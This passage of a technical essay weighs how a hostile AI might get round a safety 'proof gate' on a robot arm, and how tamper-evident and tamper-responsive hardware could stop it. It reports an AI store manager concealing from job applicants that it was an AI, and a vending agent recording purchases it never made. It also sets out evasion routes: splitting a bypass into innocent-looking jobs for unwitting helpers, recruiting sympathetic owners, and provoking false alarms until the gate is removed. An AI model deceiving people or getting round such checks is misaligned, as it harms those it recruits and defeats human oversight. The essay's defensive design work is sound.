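By 31 May the market was larger. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5% required physical action. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779, and the study didn't follow tasks to completion. An agent can therefore easily advertise for physical help, but nobody has shown how reliably it gets that help. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that total doesn't show how many belong to people who could replace a motor drive.

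There is better evidence on managing people and money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year shop lease in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. RetailWire reported that it didn't tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it reasoned that disclosing it would deter good candidates. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot the attendance policy it had written, and only afterwards, in August, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

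*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another Andon agent that lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived together, and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. Such lapses would hinder a bypass that needs six matching drives and several helpers, but a designer shouldn't count on them to last. The same agent refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter of authority. These refusals are reassuring, but a proof gate is meant for cases where the AI's own restraint fails.

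### Jobs that hide their purpose

Workers on RentAHuman see a task description but not the plan behind it. They also can't tell who is hiring them, since the site's data listed the poster's type as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a scheme in which one worker creates an account and another uses it, and neither knows about the other. With a robot arm, one person might buy a part, another accept the delivery and a third install it, and only the third would have any reason to wonder about the arm.

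Marketplaces could screen tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar applied seven simple rules that flagged 52 tasks in their sample, 51 of which they themselves coded as abusive. But the rules check for suspicious wording, contacts and prices, so a careful poster could avoid them by rephrasing the task or splitting it up. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for filters that can assess combinations of harmless-looking steps, but even these would miss steps that an agent arranges on another site.

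However many people take part, one of them eventually has to touch the device, which gives the arm's manufacturer an advantage. The manufacturer can put a notice inside the housing to warn that person that the next step disables a safety check, and include a number to call. The notice costs almost nothing and supplies the information the AI left out.

### Supplying the missing skill

In August 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI could help non-specialists work with unfamiliar robots (*Project Fetch*, 2025). It randomly split eight researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams that tried to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long.

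Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice online, abandoned the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Connecting to unfamiliar hardware is the main skill needed to command an arm from an unapproved controller. But the test compared only two teams on one day, and the participants used Claude daily at work, which may have exaggerated the difference.

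In the follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempt the programming tasks without the novices. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. In under 10 minutes, the model finished the four tasks that both teams had completed, which had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had been unable to do the tasks by itself. Opus 4.7 still couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back.

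For tasks like these, the helper no longer needs to understand robots, only to connect a laptop and click "approve". A much larger experiment suggests that manual work is different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of hands-on procedures. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

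With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The AI group also got further through most procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

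*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much clearer gain on computer-based biology questions, where AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Together, the two studies suggest that AI supplies knowledge more readily than manual skill. Neither study involved motors, and Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so a designer should assume that the difficulty of manual work may become less of a barrier.

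### Persuading people to act

Some people will need persuasion as well as a fee. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The advantage came largely from the amount of text AI could produce. When limited to human speed and message length, AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

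Agreeing with a proposal doesn't mean acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a short conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

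Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, and the participants were paid volunteers, so these figures can't predict how many technicians would disable a safety check. The finding about existing supporters is more useful, because an owner already annoyed by needless stops resembles a sympathetic voter and may need little more than instructions. Reducing false rejections won't weaken a hostile AI's incentive to bypass the check, but it will leave fewer people receptive to the AI's proposal.

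### What cheap expertise does at each position

To see which designs suffer most, divide the cost of a bypass into specialist work, manual work and parts. Suppose that a job takes h_s hours of specialist work and h_m hours of manual work at w euros an hour, plus parts worth P. If AI makes the specialist work k times faster, the cost becomes

C = w·h_s/k + w·h_m + P.

The table uses w = 60 and k = 18, roughly the ratio between the Claude team's time and that of Opus 4.7 alone. The hours and prices are illustrative.

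| Position of the check | Specialist hours | Manual hours | Parts | Cost without AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | 16 | 0 | €0 | €960 | €53 |
| Controller firmware | 40 | 2 | €1,000 | €3,520 | €1,253 |
| Motor driver that requires permits | 60 | 40 | €5,000 | €11,000 | €7,600 |
| Power electronics, enabled by a plain 24-volt line | 0 | 1 | €0 | €60 | €60 |

A check in planning software loses 94% of its protection by this measure, and a check in firmware loses 64%. Much of the firmware's protection came from a secret protocol or an awkward configuration, which an AI can work through quickly. The permit-checking driver loses only 31%, since somebody still has to buy and install six drives. The plain 24-volt line was already easy to defeat, and the helper may no longer need an electrician's training with an AI's guidance.

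The real value of k could be much lower for an arm with an unpublished protocol, or higher with a newer model. However large k is, the cost can't fall below w·h_m + P, so a designer who expects AI to improve should spend money on raising that floor. Building the driver into the motor raises it by adding manual work. Requiring scarce parts also helps, but a part is scarce enough only if few suppliers sell it and they check who is buying. Ordinary drives are expensive, but an agent with a budget can order them. Special tools help in the same way as scarce parts if the manufacturer tracks them and authorises each use.

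When expertise is easy to get, the people who can sign, or who hold the service software, become more attractive targets, because persuading one of them may be easier than installing six drives. That expertise doesn't help anyone forge a sound digital signature.

### Two-person rules

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve an action, such as switching off the permit check for a repair. If an AI wins over each person with probability q, and the two decide independently, it wins over both with probability q². With q = 0.05, that is 1 in 400.

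The protection is much weaker if any two people from a large group will do. Suppose that the AI can approach all 20 technicians in a service department. The probability that at least two agree is

1 − (1 − q)²⁰ − 20q(1 − q)¹⁹,

which is about 26% for the same q. A one-person rule would fail 64% of the time, so the second approval still helps, but it helps far more when the manufacturer assigns a specific pair to each job. Tegmark and Omohundro's warning about small groups applies to that pair, which is a reason to change it from job to job and keep the rota private.

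Two approvals also add little protection if both people rely on the same false work order. The second technician should inspect the machine and call the site on a number already on file, rather than reread a document that an AI may have written. If the owner works alone, the manufacturer or an insurer could give the other approval, but this would add delay and make the owner more dependent on that company.

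### Every helper is a possible witness

An AI that recruits people also risks exposure, since each of them may refuse, talk to a colleague or call the manufacturer. If two of the 20 technicians in the example above agree, 18 refuse. If each of those 18 independently reports the request with probability 0.2, the chance that nobody does is 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%. The manufacturer would then probably hear of the attempt, though perhaps too late to stop it.

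Splitting the job weakens this defence. With n helpers who each report it with probability r, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

One helper who understands the whole plan might have a 30% chance of reporting it. Ten helpers who each see only an innocent-looking fragment might each have a 1% chance, so the chance that at least one reports it is only about 10%. Using more helpers therefore makes exposure less likely if each helper's chance of reporting falls faster than the number of helpers grows.

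The marketplace data give little reason to rely on people refusing suspicious requests. A request for help with one-time login codes attracted 79 applications, and one for mass account creation attracted 87. Some applicants might not have done the work, but the suspicious wording clearly didn't stop them from applying.

Records are more promising. In 37.1% of the listings YeckehZaare examined, the requester asked for photographs as proof of completion, and in 30.9%, for proof of the worker's identity. These could help an investigator, but the worker sends them to the requester, who may be the adversary. These records protect the arm only if the marketplace keeps copies and an inspection gives someone a reason to ask for them. A visible trace on the device therefore matters, because it can start an inquiry even if no helper speaks up.

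None of these studies measured how often people refuse to disable a safety device. A manufacturer could measure this using a harmless decoy arm, with an ethics board's approval. It would hire people for a routine repair, give half of them an AI assistant, and include an instruction to defeat a mock check. The number who refuse or report the instruction would replace the guesses for q and r. The time the others take would show how much the design's protection had depended on expertise.

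## Adding tamper evidence and tamper response

Even if no helper reports a bypass, it usually involves a physical change, because somebody has to open a joint, move a cable or swap a board. A designer can make that change harder, visible afterwards, detectable while it happens, or useless to the person who makes it. Each aim needs its own devices.

### Four aims

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, distinguish four functions that product descriptions often run together:

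| Aim | What it does | Example on a robot joint |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance | Makes entry slow or expensive | Resin around the driver and the motor terminals |
| Tamper evidence | Leaves a sign for a later inspection | A numbered seal across the housing |
| Tamper detection | Senses an intrusion as it happens | A conductive mesh inside the housing |
| Tamper response | Acts automatically on a detected intrusion | A circuit that erases the driver's secret key |

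Bypassing the check is worthwhile when G > C + pF, where G is the gain from the bypass, C is its cost, p is the probability of a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty. Tamper resistance raises C, and tamper evidence raises p. Tamper response lowers G, because the person ends up with a machine that won't move. Detection has no effect until a circuit or a person acts on the alarm.

### What seals can do

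A seal shows that someone went in but doesn't keep them out. An intruder defeats it by leaving behind a seal that looks intact, either the original or a counterfeit. Cutting the seal off doesn't defeat it, because the next inspector would notice.

Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory, spent years testing how hard seals are to defeat. Warner and Johnston (2010), in *Chirping Tag and Seal*, give results for 244 designs, mechanical and electronic. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and 19% played a part in nuclear safeguards. The attacks needed one practised person and low-tech tools:

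| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Time to devise it | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |

Expensive seals were barely harder to defeat. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but across 393 attacks the correlation between price and attack time was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation. On the team's straight-line fit, a seal that costs $100 more takes 27 seconds longer to defeat. The level of technology was only a slightly better predictor of attack time, with a correlation of 0.19. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), an earlier report from the team, also found that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

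These figures are at least 16 years old and come from specialists whose job was to find attacks. An ordinary owner would probably need longer to devise a method, but someone has to devise it only once, and an AI could help.

In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005), Johnston writes that his team could defeat every seal it had studied and that he expects this always to be so, but he calls it a mistake to give up on seals for that reason. He thinks a seal can detect tampering effectively if its users know the likely attacks and apply it diligently, and that cheap countermeasures nearly always exist. According to the 2002 report, users almost never adopt these countermeasures.

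The formula shows why the inspection programme matters more than the seal. At €60 an hour, 43 seconds of work costs 72 cents, so a seal adds almost nothing to C. Its value comes from raising p, the chance of discovery. If the penalty is €5,000, an inspection programme that raises p from 5% to 50% raises the expected penalty from €250 to €2,500. To achieve that, the manufacturer has to control the supply of blank seals, record each serial number, have inspectors handle defeated seals during training, and examine removed seals. How often to inspect depends on the machine and the harm it could do.

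Someone other than the adversary also has to inspect the seals. If the owner of a robot arm is the one tampering with it, and nobody else inspects its seals, nobody else will learn of the tampering. Anyone who can require a gated arm, such as an insurer, could also send an inspector.

### Evidence that disappears

An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives an intruder time to hide the sign. Johnston's alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, stores a secret when someone installs it and erases the secret when someone opens the container. To avoid detection, the intruder would have to recreate the erased secret rather than hide a sign of tampering.

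One prototype seal, the Time Trap, displays a code when the container opens. Only the seal's owner can predict how the code changes over time, and opening the container erases all future codes. The parts cost less than $8. The owner can also catch an inspector who claims to have checked a seal without doing so, because that inspector won't know the code.

The same idea works for live monitoring. An alarm signal is easy to block, so Warner and Johnston's "Town Crier" system sends a coded "All OK" message at regular intervals, and a missing message or a wrong code counts as an alarm. They tested it on trucks for 193 hours, sending one message per second. Only one of 697,197 messages failed to arrive, none had a wrong code, and the system detected all 36 intrusions.

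That record is encouraging but short. With 36 successes and no failures, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%. The developers ran the trial themselves, and Warner and Johnston acknowledge that nobody independent had assessed their anti-evidence seals. The trial also lost one message in 193 hours. If a missing message stops the machine, an arm that runs 2,000 hours a year would stop needlessly about ten times a year at that rate, unless it tolerated a single missed message.

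When a robot's checker sends short-lived permits to the motor drivers, each driver can send back an "All OK" message with a fresh keyed checksum while its enclosure is intact. If the messages stop, the checker stops renewing the permits and the arm brakes. Nobody can fake the message without the driver's key, and erasing the key stops the messages permanently.

### Conductive meshes

A mesh is a thin conductor that runs back and forth over the inside of a housing. A circuit inside the housing measures the conductor's resistance. If a drill cuts the conductor, the reading changes and the circuit erases the secret keys. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the version around an IBM security module, a flexible wrapping with tracks on four layers and a coating of opaque resin.

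Geometry sets the smallest hole that a mesh is sure to catch. If the tracks have width w and the gaps between them width g, a drill is certain to sever a track wherever it enters only if its diameter is at least

D = 2w + g.

In the worst case, the drill leaves a sliver along one edge of a track, so the hole must span the rest of that track, the gap and the whole of the next track before it breaks a track completely. Tracks and gaps 0.1 millimetres wide therefore catch every hole at least 0.3 millimetres across. If they are 1 millimetre wide, they are certain to catch only holes at least 3 millimetres across.

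A security module needs the finer mesh because a thin probe may be enough to read a key. Driving a motor from outside requires room for much thicker wires, since each of the motor's three leads needs about a square millimetre of copper to carry 10 amps. A coarser mesh or a few switches may therefore be enough around the motor terminals, but the motor driver's key still needs the finer mesh.

The mesh must have power from the moment it leaves the factory, even in a warehouse, so it needs a battery. Once the battery runs down, the keys are gone and nobody can tell whether the housing is still intact. Batteries and sensors also limit the temperatures at which the module can operate. IBM specified one such module for 10 to 35°C. Manufacturers typically ship these devices in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or vibration in transit could set off a false alarm. Electronics inside a motor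 housing may run 50°C above room temperature, or at about 70°C, so a designer can't simply put an existing module into a robot joint.

The best meshes have a good public record. Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that four devices on sale held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, and that nobody had publicly broken any of them. Someone had broken an older IBM device, though, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. The cost of doing so per device is unknown.

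### Radio waves inside a housing

Radio sensing protects a volume instead of a wall. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the signal that arrives. Staat and colleagues measured signal strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compared each value h with a reference value h₀, recorded when the case was known to be sound:

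d = 1 − 2·h·h₀/(h² + h₀²).

The result is 0 if the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. A signal that drops to half its reference strength gives 0.2. The system averages d over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Dividing by h² + h₀² keeps strong frequencies from masking changes at weak ones.

For the main test, a positioning robot pushed a needle 1 millimetre thick 40 millimetres into a working server over ten days, while the processor alternated between idling and full load. The researchers first recorded 300 normal measurements and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold just high enough to avoid every false alarm, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions, missing 8% to 23%.

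All 117 positions lay in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The antennas could detect very little in other parts, which would need more antennas. The researchers also set the threshold so that this same experiment produced no false alarms, so the result doesn't show how often false alarms would occur in use.

In a follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) pushed a thinner needle into a desktop computer at 250 positions. The system missed no insertions with 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, but missed 77.2% of them with 20 megahertz. A band as wide as 7 gigahertz may conflict with radio regulations. The researchers then used a panel of 64 small reflectors that can switch how they reflect the waves. Across 50 random settings of the panel, the miss rate in one narrow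 band ranged from 36% to 70%. Changing the settings unpredictably also makes it harder for an attacker to feed the receiver a false signal.

Moving metal is the main difficulty in a robot. The laboratory instrument took 250 milliseconds per measurement, and a joint turning at 1 radian per second moves 0.25 radians in that time, so the reference would no longer apply. A designer could measure only while the arm is parked, or confine the sensing to a compartment with no moving parts. Staat and colleagues also left mechanical shock, humidity and strong vibration for later work, and a robot joint may encounter all three.

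### Enclosures that supply the key

It is possible to do without the battery by making the key depend on the wall itself. The cover that Immler and colleagues built contains a fine grid of electrodes. Small manufacturing variations give each cover its own pattern of capacitances, which a circuit inside can measure. Engineers call such an object a physical unclonable function, or PUF. When the device starts, it goes through these steps:

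1. It checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the capacitances between them.
3. It combines the measurements with correction data from the factory to rebuild the key.
4. It uses the key to decrypt and authenticate its stored secrets.
5. It keeps monitoring the cover while it runs.

If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the capacitances change and step 3 produces the wrong key, so the secrets stay encrypted. The device needs no battery to protect them.

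Immler and colleagues aimed to detect holes 0.3 millimetres or wider. They made 115 covers with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology, measured how the covers varied, and subjected them to physical attacks and environmental tests. They report that the results support the design. They compare their target with level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the second-highest level, but this does not mean the covers are certified to that level.

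Noise and ageing also change the capacitances, so the correction data have to correct for small changes without correcting for the effects of a drill. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) calculates that, in a practical scenario with three bits from each measuring cell, a key with 128-bit security needs at least 459 cells. That is 1,377 measured bits, or nearly 11 for each bit of security. The extra bits allow for noise and for whatever an attacker could still read from the undamaged part of the foil. The paper also proves that earlier correction schemes could not reach the required security without leaking information about the key. These are theoretical limits, so they can rule out a design with too few cells but can't show that a particular foil works.

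Designers usually aim for a start-up failure rate of one in a million or one in a billion. If an arm has six such enclosures and is started twice a day for 15 years, the chance that some joint fails to rebuild its key at least once is about 6% at the first rate and negligible at the second. A second attempt may succeed if noise caused the failure, so a single wrong key shouldn't trigger a permanent response.

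### When evidence is enough

According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is sufficient for AI chips with built-in rule checking if the chips only have to verify past use, because it stops anyone from secretly altering a large number of them. If the chips have to enforce a rule on future use, the enclosure must disable a chip before an intruder can get past the rule.

A proof gate is an enforcement device meant to stop the next unsafe movement, and evidence found a month later can't do that. Such evidence can still support a different claim, such as an owner's statement to an insurer that nobody has opened the arm since the last visit.

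Sampling also works much better for chips than for arms. Suppose inspectors examine 50 of 10,000 devices at random and always recognise tampering. If someone has altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one. If someone has altered only one robot arm, they have a 0.5% chance of finding it.

How well tamper evidence deters an adversary depends on whether they mind being found out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) uses a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and fear discovery to those who spend heavily and don't care about it. A technician who wants to finish a repair and keep a job is near the cautious end. An owner whose insurance depends on the gate may spend more but still has to hide the tampering. A hostile AI that needs only one unchecked movement may not care about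 discovery, and its helper may not know there is anything to hide. The design needs a tamper response against that adversary.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that an attacker who must stay hidden fails after a single mistake, whereas an open attacker can keep trying. Still, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee protection against a highly capable adversary, so the paper supplements enclosures with cameras, sensors or guards. Unlike a data centre, a small workshop usually can't have all of these.

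### A response that stops a motor

Erasing a key disables a device only if the device needs that key to work. An AI chip, for example, may need its key to decrypt the firmware it starts from. Petrie and Aarne warn that even this is fragile, because one leaked copy of the firmware could make every disabled chip work again. In a robot joint, erasing the driver's key stops that driver from accepting permits, but another drive can still turn the motor.

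Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2025), in *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks*, reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and found that sound cryptographic design could prevent most of them. But cryptography protects a connection only if both ends can run a cryptographic protocol. Analogue control lines and simple logic can't, so tamper detection has to cover them. They add that researchers have published few measurements of how well such detection works against realistic attacks.

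The link between driver and windings therefore needs a physical response. The methods for chips don't transfer easily, because they rely on structures so thin that a small charge can destroy them. Melting one centimetre of copper wire with a one-square-millimetre cross-section takes about 55 joules, and storing that much energy at 48 volts takes a capacitor of nearly 50,000 microfarads, which is too large for many joints. Petrie and Aarne also mention reactive materials that burn out a chip, but these would be hard to justify in a machine that works beside people.

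A lock is more practical. Many joints already have a brake that a spring closes and electric current holds open. The enclosure could contain a latch that keeps the brake closed after an intrusion until an authorised technician resets it. Someone could still dismantle the brake, but that adds manual work, the kind that AI assistance reduces least. The arm must come to a controlled stop before the latch engages, and rescuers need a quick way to free anyone trapped against it. That release must not allow anyone to run the arm. For example, it could let people push the joint by hand while the motor stays disconnected.

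Other differences between the two settings also affect the design:

| Condition | AI chip in a data centre | Robot joint | Effect on the enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Up to about 1,200 watts per chip, with fans or liquid cooling | Less heat, but little airflow and hot windings nearby | Sensors and any battery must tolerate high temperatures |
| Vibration | Mostly fans and pumps | Gears, knocks and emergency stops | The threshold must allow for them, which may hide small intrusions |
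| Connections | Mostly digital links that can authenticate both ends | Copper leads that can't | The leads must lie inside the enclosure |
| Servicing | Operators can seal in spare chips and leave failed ones alone | The arm stops if one joint fails | Someone has to open the enclosure and arm it again |

The hardest choice is how to allow for servicing. A technician can't open a mesh and seal it again, so each repair needs a new enclosure. A radio system can record a new reference after the repair, which is cheaper, but a dishonest technician could add a part and then record its presence as normal. The manufacturer should therefore treat every new reference like a change to the safety rule, requiring a second person's approval and an inspection of the open joint before anyone closes it.

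In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider it very difficult to ensure that nobody can swap out the protected chip in a military drone during a conflict. A privately owned robot arm has the same weakness, though its owner usually has fewer resources than an army.

### False alarms and deliberate triggers

A sensor that takes four measurements a second takes about 126 million a year, so even a very low error rate can produce false alarms. If one measurement in a billion produces a false alarm, an arm with six such sensors has about three false alarms every four years. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about large clusters of chips, where a rate that seems harmless for one chip can disrupt the whole system. A ten-day test can't establish a rate as low as one in a billion, because it includes at most 3.5 million measurements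 per sensor.

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more intrusions. If each sensor independently detects 90% of intrusions, both will detect 81% of them, and at least one will detect 99%. The two sensors should also use different physical effects, because otherwise a hard knock might set off both.

It makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence:

- After one odd reading or a few missing messages, the arm makes a controlled stop and asks for an inspection. It can resume once an authorised person has cleared it.
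- If two kinds of sensor agree, the driver erases its permit key and the brake latch engages. A technician has to inspect the joint and pair the driver again.
- Permanent destruction is worth considering only if a single unapproved action could be catastrophic and the owner has accepted the risk of losing a sound machine.

Erasing a key early is a reasonable precaution if the manufacturer can install a new one cheaply, but a bad one if the only company that can install it has closed.

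Some attackers may want to trigger the tamper response. Staat and colleagues note that jamming their radio would do so, and conclude that an attacker gains nothing. That holds for a thief who wants the keys, but a competitor who wants to halt a production line would gain, as would an extortionist. A hostile AI could also gain by having someone cause repeated alarms until the owner removed the gate in frustration. False rejections of safe movements have the same effect.

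Petrie and colleagues keep the detection and response circuits separate from the processor that checks the rules, so that nobody can sabotage the device by triggering them over a network. A robot's designer can do the same and let the checker request only a reversible stop. Physical events can still trigger the response. The enclosure should record which sensor reacted and when, in memory that survives the response, because an investigator will otherwise struggle to tell an attack from a fault.

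Cankaya thinks that ambiguity threatens the whole arrangement. Cheating is less risky when people can always blame a malfunction, but nobody will accept for long a system that treats every malfunction as cheating. The paper recommends learning the typical false alarms before deployment and agreeing in advance on the steps of an investigation. For a leased robot, the contract could specify who inspects the arm after an alarm and who pays for the lost time.

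### Attestation

Attestation lets one device check another's software from a distance. The motor driver uses a secret key to sign the program fingerprint from secure boot together with the random number from a proof of execution. The checker verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.

This would reveal an AI that had altered the driver's software over the network, and the checker could then refuse to send permits. The statement can also include the state of the enclosure and how many times someone has opened it. But like a proof of execution, it describes only the device that signs it, so it can still be true after someone connects the motor to a different drive.

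The signature can also be trusted only while the key stays secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that hobbyists with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from current servers and sign false statements. A motor driver has different electronics, so the figure doesn't apply directly, but a buyer should ask whether the manufacturer's attestation claims still hold when the owner is the attacker.

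### What European law requires machines to record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, requires some records. It replaces the Machinery Directive and, as corrected in 2023, sets 20 January 2027 as its main application date. Manufacturers should check whether later amendments have changed that date.

Under the regulation's rules on protection against corruption, a machine must collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or illegitimate, in its safety-critical software, and of changes to the installed software or its configuration. It must also collect evidence of interventions in hardware that transmits signals or data and is relevant to connecting to or accessing that software. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely. Logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each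 upload, so that the manufacturer can show a national authority that the machine complies.

For a proof-gated arm, these rules would probably cover a change to the checker, an edited safety rule, or a service mode that turns off the permits. They fit less well when someone connects the motor leads to another drive, because the leads give no access to software. Where the risks warrant it, the regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. An owner who bypasses the gate on their own arm may not count as a third party.

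The required evidence does not have to stop the machine. A log in the controller also does not record movements that another controller commands. To make the record reveal such a bypass, a manufacturer could put a sealed position sensor in each joint to count its movements independently. If the sensor has recorded 5,000 movements and the checker has approved only 4,000, an inspector knows that something else has been driving the arm.

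## Judging claims that a device is provably tamper-proof

A test of an enclosure covers only the attacks someone thought to try. A proof could also cover attacks nobody has invented yet, which would be valuable against an AI that might invent one. A buyer who sees the word "provably" in a brochure or paper needs to know what the proof covers and what it assumes.

### The argument from completeness

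Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof can protect people against a sufficiently capable adversary. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem. A theory is a set of axioms, and a model of the theory is any situation, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms hold. The theorem is that a statement true in every model of a theory has a proof from the axioms. So if a statement φ has no proof from the axioms of a theory T, then φ is false in at least one model of T.

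Suppose it is impossible to prove from a device's description that nobody can get inside without setting off the alarm. Then some situation fits the description and still lets an intruder in unnoticed. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may well find out how.

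This is correct for a digital machine with finite memory if T specifies which state follows from every state and input. In principle, one could list all the states the machine can reach. If none is unsafe, the list amounts to a proof, and if one is unsafe, the path to it is an attack. But a machine with unlimited memory can be safe even though T doesn't prove it. The model in which φ fails may then be abstract, with the failure coming after an infinitely large number of steps.

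The theorem also doesn't limit how long a proof can be. A controller with 64 kilobytes of memory has 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ possible states, so a usable proof has to exploit the structure of the program.

### From a theory to a box of metal

Nobody has a complete description of a sealed robot joint. A conductive mesh, for example, is certain to catch any drill at least as wide as two tracks and the gap between them. Suppose the description T gives the track width as 0.1 millimetres but omits the gap. Then we can't prove from T that the mesh catches every 0.3-millimetre drill, because a mesh with 1-millimetre gaps also fits the description. But the mesh in the actual joint may have 0.1-millimetre gaps and catch them all, in which case the proof fails only because the description is incomplete.

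Now suppose that T gives both widths as 0.1 millimetres, so the proof succeeds. If the factory etched one batch badly and left gaps of 0.5 millimetres, the joints from that batch are not models of T, and the proof doesn't apply to them. The proof covers every model of T, but to apply it to a particular box, a buyer also needs the premise that the box satisfies T. For that, someone has to measure the box or trust whoever built it.

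Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this problem, and their list of research challenges includes a framework for bounding the errors that arise when engineers treat a physical object as a computation. They also warn about flaws hidden during manufacture, such as an extra capacitor on a chip that charges whenever a program runs a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door. They propose provably protected manufacturing, records of where each part has been since it was made, and hardware that is easier to inspect. These are research goals, so a vendor can't cite the paper as evidence that a provably tamper-proof device exists.

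### What a proof of tamper detection would contain

Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack. They suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, with a precise contract for when to warn other devices and when to erase secrets. They leave the mathematics to others, but for a secret key the central claim could take this form:

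t_alarm(a) + t_erase < t_key(a)  for every attack a in A.

A is the set of attacks that the proof covers. For each attack, t_alarm is the time until a sensor reacts, t_erase is the time needed to erase the key, and t_key is the earliest time the intruder could read the key.

Even a simple proof relies on several assumptions. Suppose a sensor checks the inside of a case every 250 milliseconds, erasing the key takes another 10, and the key is 40 millimetres behind the wall. If the sensor never misses an object, the key will be erased before anything moving towards it at less than 0.04/0.26, or about 0.15, metres per second can reach it. A faster object may arrive before the key is erased, so the proof needs either a speed limit in its definition of an attack or a faster sensor.

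The set of attacks, A, is the hardest part to get right. Nobody can list every physically possible attack, so a real proof would use a narrower definition, such as "any solid object at least 0.3 millimetres wide that passes through the wall". The proof would then not cover extreme cold, radiation or interference through the power cable. The property being proved can also be too narrow, since protecting the key in the motor drive doesn't stop someone from running the motor with another drive.

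### Two critics

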